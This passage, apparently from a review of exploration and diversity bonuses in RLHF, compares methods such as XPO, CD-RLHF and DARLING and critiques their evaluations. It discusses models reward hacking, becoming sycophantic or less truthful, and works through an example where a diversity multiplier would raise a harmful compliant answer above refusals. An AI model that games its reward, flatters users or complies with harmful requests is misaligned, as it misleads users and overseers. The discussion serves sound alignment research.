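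Xie and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, XPO finds a nearly optimal model with a reasonable number of comparisons, even if the reference model rarely writes good answers. In a small first experiment, XPO matched other online versions of DPO with much less preference data. Xie and colleagues also mention two similar methods from about the same time, including SELM (Self-Exploring Language Models) by Zhang and others. Exploration helped in both.

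*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) explains that these methods all train the reward model both to fit the labels and to make the best achievable reward as high as possible. This overestimates uncertain rewards, so the language model tries answers whose rewards are uncertain. New labels then correct the overestimates, but if the reward model were frozen, they would persist and encourage reward hacking.

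The usual form of this bonus may not lead to exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, prove that under the standard KL penalty, training with the bonus leads to the same set of language models as training without it. Bradley–Terry training depends only on differences between scores, so the reward model can increase the bonus by adding the same number to every score, which leaves the optimal language model unchanged.

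With a forward KL penalty, the bonus is counterproductive because it pulls the language model back towards the reference model. XPO's published loss differs because its extra term directly lowers the probability of typical reference answers.

Li, Oh and Li propose a correction that gives a larger boost to answers that are rare under the reference model. They report that it generally improved alignment compared with iterative training without a bonus, and that the best version also beat earlier exploration bonuses. The language model sampled more answers that the reference model rarely gives.

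New labels correct only the mistakes that the labeller can see. People will reject gibberish, but they may like flattery or confident false claims, and new comparisons would then reinforce these. If the labeller is a fixed language model or reward model, the new labels repeat its mistakes. These methods also use novelty to learn what people prefer, not to keep the finished model's answers varied. Even with accurate labels, the optimal model's answers may be no more varied than before.

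### Tests of alignment

Sun and colleagues judged CD-RLHF's quality mainly by its score from the same reward model that PPO was training against, so that score can't be used to detect reward hacking. GPT-4's judgments are more independent and mostly reassuring, but they measure only overall preference.

The main text of the CD-RLHF paper reports no scores from a separate reward model and no tests of truthfulness, refusals of harmful requests or *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The DQO paper reports none of these either. On tasks other than mathematics, its quality scores come from the reward model used in training, and GPT-4o-mini and human judges compared answers only on diversity.

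Other methods have had better checks. DARLING scored well with judges not used in training, and MARA, which changes the reward to make good answers equally likely, scored well with a second reward model. These results make it less likely that severe reward hacking occurred in those experiments, but the judges and the second reward model also measure preference.

A more direct test would be to train models with and without a novelty bonus until both reach the same score on the training reward model, then compare them using a separate reward model and human judges. If the bonus makes reward hacking worse, the model trained with it should do worse on those measures. Repeating the comparison at several points in training would show whether the bonus makes over-optimisation start earlier.

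Refusals need to be tested separately because good refusals tend to look alike. Suppose a model gives ten answers to a harmful request, and nine refuse while one complies. The reward model gives each refusal 5 points and the harmful answer 1 point. DARLING multiplies each answer's score by the share of the other answers that differ from it in meaning. A refusal differs from only one of the nine others, so its reward falls to 5 × 1/9, or 0.56. The harmful answer differs from all nine and keeps its reward of 1, so training would make it more likely, even though the reward model correctly scored the refusals higher.

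A small bonus added to the score would be safer here, because it would have to make up the whole four-point gap. Developers could also leave harmful requests out of the diversity reward.

A novelty bonus could also make a model less truthful, since a factual question may have one right answer and many wrong ones. The effect on sycophancy is harder to predict. The bonus might discourage stock flattery, or it might teach the model to flatter people in more ways.
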